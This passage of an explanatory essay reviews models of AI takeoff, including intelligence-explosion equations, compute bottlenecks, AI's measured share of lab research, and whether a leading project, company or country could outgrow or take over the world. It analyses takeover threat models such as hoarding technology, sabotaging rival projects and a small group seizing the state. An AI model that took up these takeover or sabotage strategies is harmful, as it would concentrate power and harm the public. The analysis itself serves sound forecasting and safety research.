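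Suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. If r is above 1, doubling the number of researchers improves the software enough to more than double their number again, so each round is faster than the last. If r is below 1, each round increases their number by a smaller percentage than the last, and progress slows down.

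Chan and colleagues derive this from a standard equation for how research effort produces new technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI does the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1.

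Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI from past progress, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Chan and colleagues assume, based on recent progress, that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

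The same equation gives the time for software to become 10,000 times as efficient. The first two rows below assume a β of 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 10,000-fold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 123% | 24 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.39 | 76% | 18 months |

In the last row, the thirteenth doubling takes only five days. A rival four months behind on the same path would have software about 40 times as efficient as at the start, so the leader's software would be about 250 times as efficient as the rival's. A four-month lead, which is ordinary in recent AI, would matter far more than it does today.

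But the estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress slows down. The data are also indirect, because Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements developers make to a model after its main training, which would make them too low.

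With a λ of 1.40, 10,000 times as much labour would make progress about 400,000 times as fast. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, and Chan and colleagues accept that the equations may not hold for enormous increases in research labour. The equation also implies infinitely good software after 19 months, so r must fall below 1 before then. Nobody knows how much software can improve before r does.

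Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is about what happens once AI has automated the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of past software progress, including theirs, suggest that it would not accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, so any acceleration would have to come from AI.

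If people still have to do part of the research, that part can hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets a developer run more copies of its AI, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose that people do half the tasks at first, that research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and that each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human share by 0.5%. After a 10,000-fold improvement, people do 0.5% of the tasks, so the same staff can support 100 times as much research. If capability did not improve, they could support no more than before, however many copies the developer ran.

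A company could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce what the rest of the economy wants. Programs can quickly check whether a change makes training faster, but not whether a management decision or a new drug works. So a software intelligence explosion could give a project a huge productivity multiplier in AI research but a much smaller one when its output is compared with the world's, at least at first.

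### A single large insight

The foom scenario, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, starts with one large discovery by a small team. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes how such a team could outdo the whole world. In this scenario, the first discovery helps the team and its AI make many related discoveries, and the team keeps them all secret. Within days to months, the AI becomes better than everyone else combined at innovating or at stealing resources, even though everyone else also has AI and is trying to innovate and guard against theft.

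Hanson found this about as plausible as the plot of a super-villain comic. He doubted that a system's overall design matters much, and compared minds to cities and economies, which work well because of many good details rather than one clever plan. One team is unlikely to find all those details first. He also thought that most research progress came from small contributions by many people, and that geniuses mattered less than they do in popular stories.

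Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can have a very large effect, as the difference between humans and chimpanzees suggests. Hanson thought that humans had surpassed chimpanzees mainly because they could pass on what they learned, so the difference between the brains might be modest. Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to redesign itself has no precedent, because people have improved their tools and institutions but have never been able to redesign their own brains.

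Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s that could modify its own rules for finding new ideas. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won an American war-game tournament two years running, but it soon ran out of useful improvements. Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge of the world, so he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson agreed that AI mainly needed more knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that typing in facts would not produce understanding, and that Eurisko had stalled because its way of improving itself was too weak.

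In 2017 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. DeepMind gave the program only the rules of Go and had it play against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. A fairly simple design had overtaken what people had learned about the game over many centuries. Hanson answered that success at a single, well-defined task like Go is weak evidence that some simple design will do well at everything.

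Language models have since shown that one general design can learn a very wide range of tasks, which Hanson's view implied was unlikely. But they also need an enormous amount of text, and their developers spend billions of dollars on computers, which is evidence against the idea that a small team could do it alone. The transformer is probably the most important recent insight of this kind, and Chan and colleagues note that it brings large gains when training uses a lot of computation but relatively small gains when training uses little. An insight like that is most valuable to the companies that already have the most computers.

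Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. A single insight that gave a 10,000-fold improvement would exceed all of those gains combined.

Past technologies make the jump look very unlikely if we measure it by its multiple, but much less so if we measure it in years of ordinary progress, as AI Impacts did in its historical survey. Estimates of progress in AI algorithms range from about threefold a year, for the main stage of training, to tenfold a year, for everything that developers do. At those rates, a sudden 10,000-fold gain would equal four to eight years of progress, which is too little to count even as a ten-year discontinuity.

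### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, and these need computers. If a company gets 10,000 times as many researchers and no more computers, most of the new staff may have to wait. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common formula for it to AI research:

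F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is total research effort, K is computing power for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and K and L both starting at 1, if σ is 1, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so 10,000 times as much labour produces 100 times as much research. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). The computing term, 0.5/K, stays at 0.5 however much labour the company adds, so research effort can never more than double.

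| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 10,000 times the labour | Gain from unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 3,200-fold | unlimited |
| 1 | 100-fold | unlimited |
| 0.83 | 15-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 | none | none |

If Anthropic does a tenth of all AI research, it would need a multiplier of 9 to match everyone else's. It would easily pass that with an elasticity of 1 but fall short with an elasticity of 0.7. Even the highest elasticity in the table doesn't produce a 10,000-fold gain.

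Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' purchases. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If computing power can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. The data consist of 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. Using the total amount, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power replace each other easily. They then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the largest models. Each such experiment needed much more computing power as the models grew. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity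 is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

If the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as λ is greater than β. If it is below 1, an explosion also requires new ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The data are too poor to choose between the two results. Companies did not publish how much computing power they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio between research and training computing matters less than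 whether it changed over time, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the shares of spending also matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training models. If labour's exponent is a third instead of a half, 10,000 times the labour produces only 22 times as much research. The same share would reduce r from 1.39 to 0.46, and progress would slow down. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, progress accelerates only if labour's share is above 72%.

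*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Davidson published by Forethought, examines a milder bottleneck, with ρ at −0.2. Even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then speed up progress only about 30-fold. The essay quotes the research group Epoch AI, which says that little is known about the true figure and suggests looking at other parts of the economy, where inputs are often poor substitutes for each other. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and machinery, which would limit the gain to fivefold.

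Manufacturing may be a bad guide, because a researcher can redesign an experiment more easily than a machinist can work without a lathe. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones or find improvements by reasoning alone. If they learned to predict results at full size from experiments a thousandth as large, the same computers could run 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes such a factor but holds it constant, although superhuman researchers might raise it.

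Better algorithms could also reduce the computation that experiments need. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because developers use the better algorithms to train larger models, which need larger experiments. But a company could stop enlarging its models for a while and study one of fixed capability, using less and less computation as its algorithms improve.

The ceiling in the formula also depends on the starting point. In a world with today's computers and just one AI researcher, who thinks slowly, the formula with ρ at −0.2 and equal weights implies that unlimited labour could make research only about 30 times faster. Thousands of ordinary researchers have probably already exceeded that. The limit is higher than the formula suggests if companies today have too few researchers for their computers, and lower if they already have too few computers.

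A different bottleneck arises if good algorithms work only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm doesn't help until the company has more computers to train with, so progress stops if computing power is fixed. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building larger models each year. If they had to keep using the same computers, they might look for other kinds.

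Even with enough computers, a large training run can last three months or more, so at most six fit one after another into the 18 months that a 10,000-fold gain takes in the equation with r at 1.39. Developers can improve a model after its main training without starting again, and more efficient algorithms would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either method could help.

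### Gains so far

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, and the company's research may have sped up much less. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast as before. Anthropic engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI can write more lines than a person would for the same task, so output probably rose less.

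Surveys give lower figures. Technical workers told METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive in early 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models of 2026 are much better, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

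AI's direct contributions to training are easier to measure, but they have been small where developers have published numbers. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithms cutting the training time of language models by 1%. This feedback loop is stronger than the one in Grace's search engine example, but still far too weak to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Their condition for progress to accelerate without more people or computers multiplies three quantities:

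return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5 for each proportional unit of efficiency. The research gain per point must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so its release would have met the condition if it had made Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

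Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If the staff's fourfold figure is right, productivity rose by an average of 9% per point. With METR's upper figure of twofold, the average is 4%. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. So AI is speeding up research, but not enough to make progress accelerate by itself.

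However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the full fourfold gain, each of the last eight was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests that OpenAI expected AI coding to be valuable, though it did not publish the share itself.

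The effect on the rest of the economy has been much smaller. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Small gains today are weak evidence against large ones later. By the formula for partial automation, a project becomes at most five times as productive if free AI does 80% of the work, but up to 100 times as productive if it does 99%. A company could see modest gains for years and very large ones shortly before full automation. AI's rising share of the work is also weak evidence for an explosion, because the largest gains depend on automating the last 1%, and nobody knows how hard that will be.

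Current systems still fail at some research tasks. GPT-6 can't solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. But when Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with those of Mythos Preview, the model's were better 64% of the time. For Claude models released in 2025, the figure was 50%. People often expect this kind of judgement to be the hardest to automate.

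Forecasts made before these results were cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong track records whether the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such an AI would remove the human bottleneck, but its maker would still need computers to run experiments.

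## Whether a leader would be caught up or pull away

A project that gets ahead has to decide whether to sell its technology or keep it to itself. Selling brings in money, but it also makes customers more productive and lets rivals learn something about how the technology works. A project that doesn't sell needs someone else to fund it. Christiano and Kokotajlo argued about this choice in 2019, in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay about soft takeoff.

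### Selling or hoarding

Christiano thinks a project that hoards its inventions would fall behind its competitors. Companies let others use their inventions because the others pay, and the payments fund further inventions. A project that refuses to sell has less money, so it can afford fewer computers. He thinks this would hold until the project was a large fraction of the world economy. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world by selling products and wouldn't need secrecy.

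Kokotajlo had started from a simple model. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and chooses whether to publish them. It can use its own discoveries and any that others have published. Suppose the leader makes ten discoveries a year and publishes none, while 100 other projects make five each and publish them all. After three years, the leader can use 1,530 discoveries and everyone else can use 1,500. The leader made only 2% of the discoveries but is still ahead, by 2%. A larger lead requires the leader to make a larger share of all discoveries, or the other projects to keep secrets from one another.

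The model leaves out money, and Christiano objected to this. Kokotajlo replied that a project can hoard for several years if its backers are patient. At the time, DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company was covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. He expected investors to be just as willing to fund a company that seemed a few years from human-level AI.

The finances of AI companies in 2026 give him some support. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and spends about $34 billion a year, so it could turn away every customer and continue at its present size for almost four years. Its largest computing contracts may eventually cost $103 billion a year, and at that rate the money would last 15 months. However, investors presumably gave Anthropic most of that money because its revenue was growing fast.

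Holding back technology instead of selling it also costs a project more as the economy speeds up, because its backers could earn more elsewhere. Over three years, a dollar grows to $1.09 if investments return 3% a year, but to $8 if they double every year. In the second case, a project that holds back its technology for three years has to promise its backers more than eight times their money. Kokotajlo accepted much of this. In a fast enough boom, people who could afford to fund the leading project one year would be very poor a few years later compared with those who had sold their technology. The project would still know more than anyone else, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the world's research money.

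The cryptographer Wei Dai, who joined the discussion, thought that if AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, at least 10% of world output would go into AI research. Ten percent of world output in 2026 would be $12.8 trillion, almost 400 times Anthropic's total spending. Dai didn't see how any company, even Google, could invest on that scale without making money in the short term.

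Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the booming economy and spending the revenue on a project that kept all its discoveries secret. The project's budget would then grow as fast as the economy, even though the project sold nothing.

Wei Dai proposed a middle way for companies, which could sell services without revealing how they provide them, as Google does with its search engine, and try to stop customers from using the services for AI research. The leading AI companies now work in roughly this way. They sell access to their models but don't let customers download them, and they publish little about how they trained them. Customers pay for the company's research, and its rivals learn only what they can work out from the outside.

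Competitors can learn a lot from a leader's products and announcements. In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson points out that they can pay to use a model and then train their own models on its outputs. He also thinks OpenAI made o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it, because the announcement included a graph of how the model's performance improved when it used more computing power on its answers.

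As Grace noted, the copies of a widely sold AI don't form a single strategic actor, because different customers control them. The seller's own power comes from its profits, and competition may keep those small.

Kokotajlo doubted that any company could take over the world by selling products, however good they were. It would attract too much attention, and then governments would nationalise or tax it, or rivals would copy it. Christiano had made a similar point in a 2014 comment on Grace's post, arguing that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Christiano saw this as another reason to doubt that a small group would end up dominant, while Kokotajlo saw it as a reason for a project with that ambition to hoard.

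### Keeping secrets from everyone else

Hoarding works only if the leader can learn from the rest of the world without the rest of the world learning from it. Kokotajlo thought this was realistic. A company can keep trade secrets from the rest of the economy, though it is hard, but the rest of the economy contains so many people and groups that some of them will leak or sell what they know to the company.

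A coalition of rivals would have the same difficulty. To stop the leader from using the coalition's discoveries, its members would need something like a worldwide embargo, and a coalition with that much power could shut the leader down. Without an embargo, only a few people, such as the heads of the member companies, could know the secrets, and power would be concentrated in their hands instead. Kokotajlo also doubted that everyone would unite against the leader. Together, the second to tenth most powerful countries could defeat the most powerful one, but they rarely try. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength.

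Christiano instead expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, in which companies already keep their technology private and charge each other to use it. To use that technology, the leader would have to pay like everyone else, so it would have to sell something. Successful spying would change this, but he doubted that cutting itself off would protect a project from spies well enough to make up for the lost trade.

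They also disagreed about what AI research needs most. A secretive group can stay ahead with few computers if research mainly needs insights, but the leader has to buy a large share of the world's supply if it mainly needs computing power, energy and data. Christiano thought that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would have to be a coalition of states, unless markets had badly underpriced computers. Kokotajlo had meant only that the leader would have more than any single rival. Christiano answered that if a slight lead in size was so valuable, the market was failing on a gigantic scale, since other investors should have seen the same opportunity.

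In 2025 Kokotajlo added that AI would make secrets easier to keep. Once AI systems do the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, and a rival can't place a human spy among AI systems in a data centre. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would become harder. But he thought these accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads, and companies give away more by selling products and publishing results.

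### A country with more than half of the world's output

In a Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without conquest. He assumes that AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country can then spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

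He illustrates the idea with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y is a country's output, Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The proportional growth rate of output is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Output again follows the curve 1/(T − t), with an earlier T for the larger economy.

Suppose two countries don't trade with each other, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the leader produces 50% more than the follower. If the leader is growing at 3% a year, the follower is growing at 2%. After 20 years the leader produces 2.25 times as much as the follower, after 30 years 6 times as much, and after 33 years 51 times as much. The leader does not need better technology at the start, because its size alone makes it grow faster.

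Trade reverses the result for any country with less than half of the world's output. Countries that trade freely grow roughly as a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off from trade, the rest of the world would at first grow three times as fast, and the American share would shrink towards zero. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it produces more than half of world output.

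Davidson doubts that the United States could reach half of world output by bargaining hard over trade. It can't credibly threaten to stop trading if other countries would outgrow it without trade. An obvious compromise is to divide the gains from trade so that each country's share of output stays the same. A century of trade also hasn't given the United States a majority of world output.

He finds it plausible that a lead in AI could let a country pull away from the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces about 25% of world output, a ratio of 1 to 3 with everyone else. If that ratio rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the American share would be 73%. The same rise would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a much smaller share, so it is weak evidence that a country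 with 25% could reach 73%.

A group of allies might not need any rise. Davidson puts the European Union at about 15% of world output, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. Together with the United States, they produce 50.5%, a majority they would lose without Australia.

No country or bloc can make everything it needs, however. Companies in many countries help make advanced computer chips, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and its output would recover in 19 months if it doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. Davidson considers it more likely that the leader would withdraw from trade gradually, or would negotiate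 terms that let it pull ahead while trade continued.

This argument depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others have 40% and lose half. Each side is left with a fifth of the original total, and the leader no longer has a majority. A bloc that contained ASML and the main chip factories would be in a much better position than one that had to replace them.

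Members of a bloc might also worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or new technology for making binding commitments could prevent this. A single country also has a government that can stop regions from breaking away.

Even a very large lead could be temporary, because technology may eventually reach its limits and the followers would then catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy before other countries caught up, they couldn't close the gap by copying its technology. He leaves open whether the first country to arrive could claim a share of those resources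 far larger than its share of world output.

### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson finds diffusion the strongest of the objections he considers. Other countries can copy the leading country's discoveries, which is easier than making them. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods by copying. Competitors in ordinary industries have usually taken less time to imitate a product than the innovator took to develop it.

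A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. If an American firm sells an advanced robot to a German one, both firms gain, but other German firms can take the robot apart and learn how to build it. The two firms have no reason to care about this, so the American government would have to ban the sale, or somehow charge Germany for what its other firms learned. A ban would make both countries poorer in the short run and might hand the business to Chinese companies.

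Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to build better robots with German machines. Those robots then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies compete to provide the AI, the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit.

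He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would make one. He thinks the most likely attempt would be for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of the state might also try.

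Kokotajlo thought that Davidson overestimated diffusion, because people copy at human speed. If engineers need a year to take apart a new product and reproduce it, and the leader's technology is advancing at 100 times the normal rate, the leader makes a century of ordinary progress in that year and the copy is far out of date by the time it is finished. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as it speeds up invention.

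Much of the disagreement is thus about how good the followers' AI would be. If it made their engineers 20 times as fast, they would need 18 days to copy the product, and the leader would make five years of ordinary progress in that time. If it made them 100 times as fast, they would be only one year of ordinary progress behind, the same as without AI. Kokotajlo expected followers to be months behind in AI at the crucial time, with much less capable systems. Davidson thought followers might be able to buy the leader's own AI, especially if several companies were selling it. But a company with no competitors would have good reason to refuse to help anyone copy its products.

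Existing companies could also slow the leader down by bargaining. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any new chip-making machines, or wait six months and work with the second-place AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought that a company with vastly superhuman AI could buy ASML, steal its data, bribe its staff or persuade its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hackers could steal ASML's most important knowledge, since much of it is in people's heads. ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so replacing them would take months even with much better technology, and the leader might not have that long.

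The leader would have more time if it sabotaged the other AI projects, because ASML would then have no other project to wait for. Davidson considered this Kokotajlo's best argument. Kokotajlo suggested that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it began a very fast takeoff six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

### A company with a trillion dollars of physical capital

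A company faces the same problem from a much smaller starting point. Davidson argues at the end of the Forethought essay that the company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, because human thinking would be negligible next to its AI's. But production also needs physical capital such as machines, buildings and vehicles, and most of that would belong to others.

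Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at $400 trillion, or four times a world output of roughly $100 trillion. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has another nine months before a rival matches its AI. Buying the rest is out of the question, so the company has to use its machines to build more machines. If its capital doubles every month, after nine months it has

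$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. With world output at $128 trillion, as in 2026, the rest of the world's capital would be about $512 trillion too, and the company would only draw level.

Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after the development of AI that can do all human work. Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, so at that rate the company would need 8.6 years to catch up even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. If the rest grew at 3% a year, the company would need nine years. If the rest adopted some of the new technology and doubled its capital every two years, the company would need about 17 years, and if everyone doubled every year, it would never catch up. No recent lead in AI has lasted close to even 8.6 years.

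The total of $400 trillion may be the wrong target, since much of it would be of little use for building robots. If only a tenth of it mattered, the company would need 5.3 doublings, which would take more than five years at one doubling a year, or about five months at one a month. Christiano's billion-dollar team would need almost 19 doublings to reach the full $400 trillion. To get there in nine months, it would have to double its capital about every two weeks.

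Davidson judged it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world. It would have to get a monopoly on the best AI and quickly build machines that reproduce themselves, without the government stepping in. The government would have strong reasons to step in, because the company could use its factories to make weapons. A company would, however, have less trouble than a country keeping its technology from spreading, because it can decide by itself what to sell.

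He later revised the estimate upwards. A commenter asked why he had used the doubling time from just after the arrival of human-level AI, even though the company's AI would keep improving. The commenter also noted that doublings can speed up. If the doubling time halves with every three doublings, it can start at 2.4 months and the company still reaches $400 trillion in nine months.

Davidson had reasoned that factories improve mainly through production experience, so if the rest of the world still had more factories when it caught up in AI, it would produce more, learn more and stay ahead. But he came to think that much more intelligent AI might learn far more from each machine it built. The company would also keep its advantage after rivals reached human-level AI, until its own software explosion had run out and theirs had caught up. So he now thinks the relevant doubling time is the one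 just after a software intelligence explosion, when robots might be able to reproduce in about a month.

In the scenario Davidson then found most plausible, the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of physical capital. If its capital doubles every month for six months, it ends up with $16 trillion, or 4% of what the rest of the world has. But if the doubling time starts at a month and halves with every three doublings, the company passes the rest of the world's $400 trillion after four months. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how fast machines can reproduce, and nobody has built a factory that copies itself even in a year. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though he thought its chances were better than before.

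### Two rival blocs

The country in Davidson's model needs more than half of world output because he assumes that a larger economy grows faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at RAND, sets size aside and asks when a lead in technology widens by itself. He models two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, and defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation where the leader's gains keep producing further gains until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

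He tracks the gap between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, in their computing hardware and in their other capital. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are equal. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations describe the gap in quality, Δx, and the gap in use, Δz:

rate of change of Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

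rate of change of Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it more, for instance through the data it collects. ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. λx and λz describe what each gap does by itself. If λx is −0.14, the follower's copying would halve the gap in quality every five years. If λx is positive, the leader's better AI helps it to build better AI still, and the gap widens.

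When λx and λz are both negative, the lead widens if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between better AI and wider use, and the right side is the strength of catching up. Suppose that λx and λz are both −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead closes. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead widens, even though the follower never stops copying. A decisive advantage therefore doesn't require AI that improves itself, but it may develop very slowly. In the second case, a leader that starts with 10% more income per person takes about 39 years to become 100 times as rich as the follower.

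If the leader doesn't have enough computers to use its AI as widely as it would like, its lead depends on how much hardware it can buy. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, which improves the AI and raises income again. With capital that adjusts quickly, the lead then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ is how strongly higher income speeds up hardware investment and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. With λx at −0.15 and the other quantities in the middle of the ranges Sytsma considers, the left side is about 0.026 and the right side about 0.028. The lead would close, but only just.

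Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which it pulled ahead of the follower for reasons outside the model. Investment responded to productivity either quickly or slowly. The table shows how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

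| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of runs, the gap tended to close. In the rest it tended to widen, but often very slowly. Where the gap widened but did not reach 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap widened, but it made extreme gaps more common.

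These percentages reflect the ranges that Sytsma drew from as much as anything about AI, so they don't estimate how likely such a gap is. He drew λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62% of runs had a positive λx, meaning that technology was self-reinforcing. In this model, a positive λx is enough to make the lead widen. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx.

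The chance of a 100-fold gap depends heavily on the range. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap. Only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so did. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought there was just a 10% chance of self-reinforcing technology would therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13% instead of 51%.

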